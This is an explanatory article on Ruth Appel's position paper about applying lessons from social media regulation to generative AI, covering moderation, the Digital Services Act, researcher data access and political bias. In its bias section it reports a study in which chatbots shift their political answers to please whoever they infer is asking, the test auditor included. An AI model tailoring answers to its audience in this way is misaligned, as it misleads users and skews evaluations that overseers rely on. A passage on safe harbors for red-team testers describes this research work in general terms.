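# Ruth Appel's ICML 2025 position paper "Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation"

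## The paper and its comparison of the two media

Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Some people want to extend existing laws to cover it, and others think it needs entirely new ones. In *Position: Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation* (2025), the communication researcher Ruth Elisabeth Appel argues, without taking a side, that both camps should use the evidence from some two decades of attempts to regulate social media, because it can save effort and prevent mistakes. She uses "regulation" to mean both formal law and the rules that companies set for themselves.

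Hers is a position paper, a conference paper that argues for a view instead of reporting a new method or result. She makes four recommendations:

1. Counter bias in AI systems, and the perception of bias, for instance through transparency, oversight boards, access for researchers and democratic input.
2. Address specific concerns such as the wellbeing of young people and the integrity of elections, and invest in trust and safety, meaning the company teams and practices that deal with abuse and harmful content.
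3. Promote computational social science, the study of human behavior and society with large datasets and computational methods.
4. Take a more global perspective.

Appel first brought the argument to a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and posted it as a preprint on 15 December 2024. ICML, another of the field's main conferences, accepted a revised version for its position-paper track. She presented it there on 15 July 2025, in the *Oral 2B Positions* session on AI regulation and safety.

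Appel was then finishing a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford. In the preprint, she disclosed two research projects with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. She writes on her homepage that she led a study of deceptive online networks, based on data from millions of US Facebook users, and worked on testing remedies for misinformation on the platform. She later moved to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and became a lead author of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, a series of studies of how people use Claude.

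### How the comparison works

Appel compares the two media by their affordances, her term for features that characterize a medium, such as connecting users to one another. She adapted the approach from Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language who in 1996 listed the features of face-to-face conversation. For example, the speakers share a place, they can see and hear each other, and their words vanish at once. A telephone call has only some of these features, and a researcher can look at the missing ones to see what the speakers have to work around.

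Appel's December 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, lists 21 features in a table. Social media and generative AI share 12 of them and differ on nine.

Two of the differences concern content moderation, which for Appel means deciding what a model may generate or what a platform may show. On a social network, other people typically see a user's post before the company removes or labels it, if it does so at all. The maker of a chatbot moderates before the user sees an answer, and mostly where the user can't see it. Training steers the model away from some answers, and a separate filter may check a finished answer against a set of rules and block it. The user may get an open refusal, or a blander answer with no sign that anything is missing. In *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri likens these filters to the moderation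 algorithms of platforms. He suspects that the filters work better, since a company like OpenAI controls both the writing and the checking.

Appel argues from the table that social media and generative AI share the features that force a company to moderate content, and that their differences, as far as regulation is concerned, are mostly of degree rather than kind. Lessons from social media may therefore carry over to generative AI.

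### What the table can support

The score of 12 to nine proves little. Appel chose the features and could have divided them differently. Treating the timing and visibility of moderation as one feature, for example, would make the score 12 to eight. The list also comes from a scheme for explaining conversation, and Clark had no reason to pick features that matter to a court. A shared feature helps the argument only if it causes the problem that a rule is meant to solve, so it doesn't help a legislator to know that people reach both media through a phone.

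Experience with moderating either social media or generative AI is at least relevant to the other, because hardly any of the difficulties depend on whether a person or a model wrote the text. A service that lets millions of people write or request whatever they like will end up with some material that is illegal or dangerous. No staff could read everything, so the company writes general rules and automates their enforcement. The automated system lets some bad material through and blocks some that is harmless. Outsiders cannot see how it works, and people who dislike the results suspect the company of taking sides.

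Appel's argument depends on a company standing between the model and its user. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it with no intermediary. By contrast, even a small, independently run social network has an operator who can delete a post. The argument therefore fits chatbots that a company hosts much better than models that people download.

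Appel's claim about degree and kind is harder to judge because the answer depends on the legal tool. Social networks also moderate some content early or out of sight. They block some uploads, such as known images of child abuse, before anyone sees them, and they push posts down a feed without telling the people who wrote them. A duty to publish moderation rules or report error rates could therefore move from one medium to the other with modest changes. A right of appeal is harder to transfer because it depends on users noticing that their posts have disappeared. Someone who gets a vaguer answer from a chatbot has no deleted post to point to and often doesn't suspect that a rule was applied. To protect that user, a regulator would have to examine the system as a whole, perhaps by sending it thousands of test questions, instead of reviewing one decision at a time.

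Liability is the hardest case for Appel's claim that generative AI and social media differ mostly in degree. A social network mostly passes on what its users write, while a chatbot's maker supplies the words. Section 230, the US provision that shields online services from liability for content that others provide, depends on that distinction. The exception matters because Abiri counts changes to liability law among the most common proposals for reforming social media.

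The table also covers generative AI only as a medium, though people use the same models for much else. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2026), Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues sorted a sample of Claude's traffic from November 2025 by task. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34% of conversations in the consumer app and 46% of business traffic through Anthropic's API. These shares may not hold for the whole industry, since Claude may attract more programmers than other chatbots do. But using a model to fix software errors is nothing like using a social network, and two decades of arguments about feeds and posts are of little help in regulating it.

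### Products that blur the line

When Appel posted the preprint, ChatGPT carried no advertising, and she contrasted the business models of the two media. That contrast weakened on 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began showing ads in the United States to logged-in adults on its Free and Go plans, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that conversations would stay private from advertisers. It later added that it was expanding the pilot.

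OpenAI's planned ads for ChatGPT resemble both search ads and social media ads. The Hacker News reported in *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI planned to place an ad below an answer when a sponsored product suited the current conversation. This is closer to a search ad than to a social media ad targeted with a profile of the user's past behavior, though OpenAI did not spell out what data it would collect to choose the ads. Users could learn why they were seeing an ad and dismiss it, as they can on social networks. A company that sells advertising also gains when people stay longer and reveal more, and because that incentive is behind many of the complaints about social media, the comparison is stronger on this point than it was when Appel made it.

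Other products belong to both media at once. OpenAI and Meta each opened a feed of AI-generated short videos in September 2025, and OpenAI began testing group chats in ChatGPT that November. By then, users of the social network X could bring the chatbot Grok into a public thread, where every reader could see its reply. X can delete such a reply after publication, as it can any other post, and the deletion is publicly visible. This narrows both of the differences in moderation that Appel describes. A regulator looking at Grok on X also doesn't need to ask whether chatbots are like social media, because Grok already operates on a social network.

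Social media companies now have to write rules for AI-generated content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of those rules, found that they vary substantially between platforms and that few platforms have a policy on who owns or authored such content. The study attributes much of this to outdated definitions in existing laws, especially copyright law, and recommends that regulators revise them. This complicates the choice Appel began with, because extending an old law to a new technology can require a good deal of new drafting.

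Appel's conclusion therefore holds up better than her table. The table describes products as of late 2024, and companies can change a feature within months. If a law defined its target by such features, companies would have a reason to redesign their products to avoid it.

### A wider family of media

Abiri reaches a conclusion close to Appel's without counting features. He groups chatbots, social networks and search engines together as "digital media platforms" because they all run on algorithms and depend on large amounts of data, a few global corporations control most of them, and they have taken over the role newspapers and broadcasters had in deciding what information reaches the public. He sees generative AI as the next step in a long development and thinks talk of a revolution has misled lawmakers.

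Abiri expects generative AI to worsen two problems that began with social media. In the "bypass effect", local editors, intellectuals and community norms lose influence as global companies take over first the distribution of content and then its production. The other problem is echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. A social network for one political faction struggles to grow because people want to be where everyone else is, but a partisan chatbot can serve a small group well because it doesn't need many users. Abiri used OpenAI's tool for customizing ChatGPT to build a bot that would reflect the beliefs of Donald Trump's supporters, and got the answer that Trump had won the 2020 election. The experiment shows that such a bot is easy to make, but not whether many people would use one or change their minds because of it. Abiri also acknowledges in a footnote that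 some researchers doubt that echo chambers exist.

One of Abiri's remedies, interoperability, shows how an analogy can go wrong. It would require competing services to connect with one another. On social media, users of a small network could then reach their friends on a large one, so the large network's size would no longer trap them. Abiri proposes the same for generative AI, to spread the benefits of network effects, but he has already argued that chatbots, once trained, are free of the network effects that hold back small social networks. He does identify a different advantage, the data that big companies already own, but connecting two chatbots would do little about that.

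Abiri is more persuasive on which existing law offers the better model. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, which he thinks suits measurable harms such as discrimination. For the media side of generative AI, he prefers the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA places heavier duties on larger services, requires companies to disclose how they moderate and recommend content, and makes the largest assess their effects on society every year. When he wrote, Abiri thought the DSA probably did not cover chatbots, since it deals with services that spread other people's content. But it also covers search engines, and chatbots now search the web. Search may prove a closer legal comparison than social media, and Appel's table leaves it out.

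### General-purpose models and long supply chains

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to borrowing old rules, though it compares generative AI with predictive AI rather than with social media. Predictive AI estimates one particular outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Regulators spent a decade building tools for predictive systems, and the researchers find that several of the assumptions behind those tools don't hold for generative AI.

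A hiring algorithm and a credit score each have a specific purpose and raise similar worries about whether decisions are fair and can be explained, so one set of principles can cover both. A general-purpose model, however, can write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code, and each use brings its own risks. Rules for the model as a whole therefore tend to target whatever is easy to measure, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which are weak indicators of harm.

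General models are also harder to test than predictive systems, which auditors can check against known outcomes because their purpose is clear. A general model has no single right answer to compare with, and its behavior changes with the wording of a request and with later adjustments. Generative AI also raises legal questions that predictive AI mostly did not, including defamation, copyright in model outputs, and help with building weapons. Each belongs to a separate body of law with its own experts.

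Finally, responsibility for generative AI is spread along a chain in which one company trains a model, another adapts it, and a third puts it into a product. Once a model has been adapted, nobody can cleanly separate the original from the changes, which makes it hard to establish who caused a harm. This problem is rare in social media law. Meta runs Facebook, writes its rules and holds its data, so legislators can address demands about any of these to Meta. The same approach works for ChatGPT, where OpenAI fills all the roles, but not for a product that a small firm has built on another company's model.

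Wang and colleagues do not reject all old law. They advise regulators to target uses and consequences, and to rely on technical properties only where rules about uses are inadequate, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of a technical rule outweigh its costs. Appel's proposal is compatible with this if it covers the uses in which a chatbot informs people, persuades them or keeps them company. Social media offers hardly any lessons about the catastrophic risks that might justify technical rules, such as help with biological weapons.

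### Disagreement about what the lesson is

In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) also look to social media, and they urge AI companies to do the same. They have a stake in the idea because both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. The board is the best-known example of a kind of institution that Appel recommends.

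The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, thinks the comparison does more harm than good. In *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), it responds to US politicians who say that the government regulated social media too late and must not repeat the error. They assume that early rules would have made the online world better, but ITIF replies that Americans disagree about what "better" means, including whether platforms should remove more content or less. Even people who share a goal disagree about how to reach it, as Congress has over a national privacy law. Rules that pass can also backfire. ITIF says that regulation against online sex trafficking, for example, can put sex workers in danger.

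Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Appel, because she recommends learning from evidence, and evidence that a law backfired is as useful as evidence that one worked. ITIF itself draws a lesson from past internet regulation when it cites the rules on sex trafficking. It also accepts that government should address specific harms that the market handles badly, which is close to her second recommendation.

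The point about disagreement is stronger, and Appel's earlier research supports it. In a 2023 experiment, Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed people false headlines that favored one party or the other. Among those who accepted that a headline was false, Republicans were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed and more than twice as likely to consider removal censorship. Better fact-checking would not close that gap, because the two groups want different things from a moderator.

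This problem affects some of Appel's recommendations more than others. A company can publish its moderation rules or open its data to researchers while the public still disagrees about what it should remove. But nobody can write a rule to protect elections or young users until someone decides what counts as harm.

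## Transparency and researchers' access to data

Appel recommends transparency mainly as a remedy for bias and suspicions of bias. Her transparency measures are explanations for users, independent oversight bodies, access for outside researchers, and mandatory audits.

### What social media companies tried

Appel's example of an explanation is "Why am I seeing this ad?", the Facebook feature that gives users a reason for each ad. Andreou and colleagues bought ads aimed at volunteers and compared their targeting choices with Facebook's explanations. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018) reported that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Facebook added more detail in 2019, but users still can't compare an explanation with the advertiser's settings. An explanation of why a chatbot refused a request would have the same weakness, because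 the company that applied the rule would also be the one explaining it.

The outside experts on Meta's Oversight Board review only a small number of disputed cases. Meta must follow their rulings on individual posts but not their policy advice, and it funds the board through a trust. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven. Critics had already set up a rival, the Real Facebook Oversight Board, to argue for more independence, transparency and regulation. A board for a chatbot would depend even more on the company's cooperation. It would rarely have a public post to review, so it would need the company's internal rules and large samples of the chatbot's answers.

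Meta and TikTok have each offered researchers an API, an interface through which software can request data. Appel calls such efforts helpful but imperfect. One problem is that a company can end access it gives voluntarily. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024, as Boutopoulou recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026).

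Appel cites the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of mandatory audits. It requires the largest services to hire an outside auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

### The Facebook and Instagram Election Study

Appel thinks the shortcomings of past programs show what a good one needs:

- enough staff, infrastructure and money
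- persistent access, with data-retention rules that suit academic work
- freedom to publish
- helpful documentation, and company staff who tell outsiders what data exist and what is feasible
- privacy protection, for example through aggregated data
- timeliness, both in publishing results and in fixing the problems that researchers find

Appel lists the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, in which she took part, among the programs she considers helpful but imperfect. In it, Meta employees and outside academics studied how the two platforms affected the 2020 election. In some experiments, they changed what consenting users saw in their feeds and then surveyed them about their political attitudes.

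The study had ample resources, and the academics had considerable freedom to publish. Meta paid for the data collection, but the academics accepted no money from it. Meta also agreed in advance not to block a paper because of its findings. It could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet legal obligations. Outside academics had the final say on each paper. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes them as having had "full operational and intellectual independence".

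Appel's own paper from the project, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim et al., 2026), used Meta's records to measure who had seen posts from deceptive networks, groups of accounts that hide who runs them. Earlier researchers mostly had to guess, because only the platforms hold that information. The paper found that 49 networks had reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of the platform's active adult users in the US. Three of the networks accounted for more than 70% of the users reached.

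According to the same paper, Meta identified all 49 networks, and the researchers could not verify that its list was complete. They repeatedly asked for details of Meta's method but received only a limited account. The project was also slow. The team first planned to release results in the summer of 2021, according to Columbia Journalism Review, but the first four papers came out in July 2023. Appel's paper followed in April 2026, well after the next presidential election.

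Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent rapporteur and sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings. In the journal *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not consider the project a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He thought independent researchers should have the raw data and should not rely entirely on the company for funding. The Election Study met neither criterion. He also thought researchers should be able to learn how the platform works from people inside it and to set the order of the work, which the study allowed only in part. The academics learned a great deal about Meta's systems, but former employees told Wagner that Meta's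 researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer more. One academic regretted that a paper lacked data on who was connected to whom, then heard from a Meta researcher that such data could have been used. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

In one experiment, the researchers compared a chronological feed with Facebook's normal, algorithmic one. It later emerged that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed during that period, and the published paper didn't report them. Readers who took the results as a test of Facebook's everyday algorithm were therefore mistaken.

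Appel cites Wagner's article, but a program could meet all of her conditions and still let the company decide which questions researchers may ask. Her conditions describe a well-run program, but they do not include a right to data that the company would rather not share.

### How the Digital Services Act works

The DSA creates such a right, but only for the largest services. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. National authorities supervise smaller services (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). A company that runs a designated service must assess the service's "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors. It must also reduce those risks, undergo independent audits,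 publish an archive of its ads and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. Article 40(12) lets researchers, including those at nonprofit organizations, ask a company for data that is already public on its service, such as posts that anyone can read. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which might include records of how users interact with a platform or the results of its tests of new features. Only researchers vetted by a national regulator can request this data.

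The vetting is demanding. The researcher Katrin Weller went through the requirements in a September 2026 talk, which Bruns summarizes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Applicants need an academic institution, a project about systemic risks in the EU, and no commercial interests. They must meet strict security standards, show that they can't get the data another way, and apply separately for each platform. They don't have to be based in the EU. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, for most platforms Ireland, makes the decision.

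### ChatGPT as a search engine

In the preprint, Appel cited scholars who wanted to extend the DSA's rules for social media to generative AI. The European Commission has since done part of this without a new law, by designating ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE) on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

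ChatGPT qualifies because it can now search the web, and the DSA counts any service that can query "in principle, all websites" as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, cite OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Weller called the label odd and attributed it to the DSA's lack of a separate category for large AI services. The designation supports Appel's remedies more than her comparison of generative AI to social media, because the Commission relied on ChatGPT's resemblance to Google Search and not to Facebook.

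It is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and the designation does not appear to separate its functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. They also see an argument for including chat, because companies must assess risks from the "related systems" of a designated service. Even if that argument fails, they expect that OpenAI will have to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. That would cover many questions about elections or the news. It might not cover a teenager telling ChatGPT about feeling depressed, because the answer may involve no search, even though the Commission's list of risks includes harm to minors and to mental well-being.

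The designation also brings OpenAI under Article 40. The public-data route will probably be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because most conversations are private. To study users' prompts and ChatGPT's responses, researchers will need the route for non-public data.

It is hard to tell how well that route works. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, is investigating whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, threaten media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted-researcher access for this investigation. Twelve days later, Weller said that regulators had not approved a single request under Article 40(4). Both could be right if AlgorithmWatch had applied and was waiting for an answer, but in that case it did not yet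 have any data. Either way, the investigation is a close precedent for ChatGPT because it concerns AI-generated answers inside a designated search engine.

### Access in practice

X is the best-documented case of a company resisting the DSA's rules on research access. In December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million for several breaches of the DSA. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes how X restricted which researchers could apply, reviewed applications slowly, set tight quotas and banned scraping (the automated collection of data from web pages). The Commission concluded that a platform may not use high prices to limit research, reject researchers for their affiliation or location, or prohibit scraping in its terms of service.

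In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised to process applications faster, provide public data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping it. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. The board of national regulators had advised the Commission that the plan as a whole was insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. Article 40(12) has applied since 2023, so even if the plan works, researchers will have waited more than three years for X to comply with it.

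Companies also disagree with researchers about what counts as "data", which the DSA doesn't define. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, examined what companies told the Commission as it drafted the detailed rules on access. Amazon and Booking.com wanted the term to cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to providing raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create data they don't already have. The final rules give a broad list of examples, including test results, changes to moderation systems and internal documents. The dispute is likely to return with ChatGPT. A researcher studying its political answers would want the text of conversations with personal details removed, and if Meta's view prevailed, OpenAI could reply that no such dataset exists.

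The DSA relies heavily on companies' descriptions of their own risks, and a company can describe a risk accurately while playing down its own part in it. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that companies treated generative AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 reports but now consider it when assessing every kind of risk. Google, for example, added the risks that arise when people turn to AI with thoughts of suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X accepted that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discussed images made elsewhere, although the Commission was investigating X's chatbot, Grok, over such images.

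An outside auditor can challenge that kind of account but can't make the company change. The pornography site Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. So a company doesn't always get a lenient report from an auditor it pays, but the Commission still has to act on the result.

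### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act approaches transparency differently because it regulates models as well as the services built on them. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to prepare technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The duty to inform other businesses suits the long supply chains of generative AI.

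Most of this information goes to regulators and business customers. The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40, so an academic can't use it to request data on how a chatbot affects voters. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable models, but researchers again depend on a company's consent.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It covers catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but not political bias or most harms to individual users. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Its maximum penalty is $1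 million per violation, much less than the DSA's maximum of 6% of turnover would be for a company of that size.

Appel co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. The report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a safe harbor that would legally protect outside evaluators who test a system in good faith. SB 53 adopted versions of these ideas except for the safe harbor.

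Companies' voluntary disclosure has been erratic. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. Appel cited its first two editions as evidence of poor transparency. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the criteria and the set of companies, so the fall doesn't only reflect changes in companies' behavior. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. The scores predate SB 53, so they don't measure its effect.

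### Protection for outside testers

*Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* argues that social media companies have unusual influence over research because they alone have the data, whereas academics who study other industries can often generate their own. This is less of a problem for research on chatbots, because anyone can send them thousands of questions and record the answers without asking the companies for data.

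Researchers who test generative AI models often face legal obstacles. Some of the most useful tests involve trying to make a model break its rules, but a company's terms of service may forbid this, and the company could suspend the tester's account or sue. Appel notes that researchers called for safe harbors, which would protect them from such penalties, first for studies of social media and later for generative AI. This is one of her clearest examples of an idea that carried over.

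Shayne Longpre, Appel and more than 30 colleagues develop the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They propose a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. Developers would run programs to receive these reports, modeled on the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to people who find security holes, and would promise participants legal protection. Longpre and colleagues also want a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's model. Much of this comes from software security, which has more experience than social media with using outside criticism to fix problems.

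A company could withdraw a safe harbor written into its own terms, as Twitter withdrew its API, so legislation would be more durable. In September 2026, a British taskforce on access to social media data proposed a statutory safe harbor for scraping, according to Boutopoulou, lead author of its report. A similar law for AI testing would still leave a gap in the evidence, because testers can find out what a chatbot is capable of saying, but only the company has the records showing how often it says such things to real users.

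## Political bias, user safety and company research

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War got some that showed Black or Asian soldiers. Critics took the images as proof of a left-wing agenda, and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for several months. Appel opens with this episode because it resembles the older complaint that social networks censor conservatives. Her first recommendation covers both bias and the perception of it, which need separate evidence because a company can apply one rule to everyone and still look unfair, or have a slant that few users notice.

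### Bias on social media

Appel sees more suspicion than evidence of political bias on social media. She cites a 2021 review by Paul Barrett and Grant Sims of New York University, who found no evidence that platforms were biased against conservatives. Platforms did suspend conservatives more often than liberals, but conservatives also shared more misinformation. Mosleh (2024) therefore argues in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* that unequal suspensions don't prove a biased policy, though they don't rule one out either.

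Platforms also decide what to promote, and newer evidence on promotion points the other way. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either X's chronological feed or its algorithmic one. The algorithm promoted conservative content. Users who switched to it from the chronological feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Their party loyalties didn't change.

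Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to. This may explain why the Meta experiment with chronological feeds, which tested only switching the algorithm off, found no change in political attitudes.

TikTok showed a similar skew during the 2024 US election campaign. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, 2026) ran 323 automated accounts and trained most of them on videos favoring one party. The accounts trained on Republican videos then received about 11.5% more content from their own side than those trained on Democratic videos did. The researchers could not tell whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else was responsible. Neither study shows that a company meant to help one party, but together they make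 it harder to argue that the large platforms as a group disadvantage conservatives.

### Bias in chatbots

Appel finds more support for the complaint about generative AI, because several studies have placed language models left of center. Researchers usually give a model a political questionnaire and score its answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) did this with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six leaned left on three tests. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party.

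The researchers then added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share fell to 14–43%, so every model sided more often with Republicans. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard test partly measures how a model adapts to the academic it assumes is testing it.

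Their experiment clearly shows that the answers depend on who is asking. It provides less evidence about why the default answers lean left. A model that starts on the left has more room to move right, so the uneven shift is weak evidence by itself. A model's report about its questioner also may not reflect what causes its answers.

Other methods give less uniform results. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarized equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, and most gave too much space to the right. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a left-libertarian tendency in larger models that answer consistently, but warns against assuming that every model has a stable ideology. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that a small overall lean can hide extreme positions on particular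 topics that cancel each other out.

Perceptions of political bias are more consistent. The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked Americans to judge models' answers to contested political questions. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models. Respondents rated Grok the most left-wing, although its owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI.

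### Disagreement that facts don't resolve

Transparency can correct mistaken beliefs about how a company applies its rules, but it does little for people who understand a rule and dislike it. Appel's experiment with false headlines suggests that there are many such people. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) ran the experiment with 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021 and reported it in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. The probability of wanting a headline removed was 69% for Democrats and 34% for Republicans. The probability of calling its removal censorship was 29% for Democrats and 65% for Republicans.

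One possible explanation for the disagreement over removal is that people protect falsehoods that help their own party. Democrats did this to some extent, wanting to remove 75% of the headlines that favored Republicans but 64% of those that favored Democrats. Republicans made no such distinction. Some people may also not have believed the fact-checkers, since respondents rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate despite a note that fact-checkers had found them false. But the gap also appeared among people who accepted the note, so Appel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to preferences about removal itself.

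That gap may not extend to every kind of content. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, found that Democrats and Republicans agree on which hate speech to censor but don't know that they agree. In that case, publishing what people want could reduce the conflict. Preferences can also change. Appel and colleagues cite research from about 15 years earlier in which Democrats defended free speech more strongly than Republicans did. They suggest seeking agreement on procedures instead of individual posts, and studying whether both parties would accept milder measures such as warning labels. Appel lists a follow-up on language models, with the same co-authors, as work in progress.

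### Democratic input and user choice

Two of Appel's other remedies address preferences more directly. One is democratic input, for which her example is vTaiwan, an online consultation process in Taiwan. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and software identifies the statements that win support from groups that otherwise disagree. This can reveal common ground that an argument between two parties hides, but where there is none, somebody still has to impose one rule on everyone.

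Appel cites Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, as an example of user choice. Each server has its own moderation rules, and users who dislike them can move to another. This approach may suit chatbots even better, because a false post allowed on one server can spread to users of another, while a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person. Two people can therefore choose different political settings without affecting each other. Such settings risk creating the partisan echo chamber that Abiri describes. They also can't settle disputes about answers that endanger someone else, such as instructions for an attack.

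Appel took up the problem again with colleagues from computer science and political science. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no answer is neutral to everyone. A moderate view is still a political position, and silence tends to favor whoever is already stronger. Models also pick up biases from their training data and from the people who rate their answers. A developer can only approximate neutrality, and the paper proposes eight ways to do so:

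| Applies to | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refuse | The user gets no information |
| One answer | Offer related facts without answering | The reply may frustrate or confuse |
| One answer | Present all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Answer, and label the bias | The answer may still do harm |
| One system | Treat all users alike | The system can't adapt to individuals |
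| One system | Mirror each user's politics | Users hear their own views repeated |
| One system | Publish the system's biases | Users may be swayed anyway |
| All systems | Offer models with different politics | Some of the models may be unsafe |

Some of these methods conflict. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment gave conservative answers to a self-described conservative. This is neutral if neutrality means mirroring the user, but biased if it means treating all users alike. A company must choose between these definitions, and people will disagree about that choice too.

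Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a system's leanings by topic and explain where they come from. They expect its benefits to be limited, citing evidence that people who know a model is biased can still be influenced by it. The label would still help users choose a model, and many may not choose the one that flatters their political views. In Hall's study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant.

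### The federal order on "woke AI"

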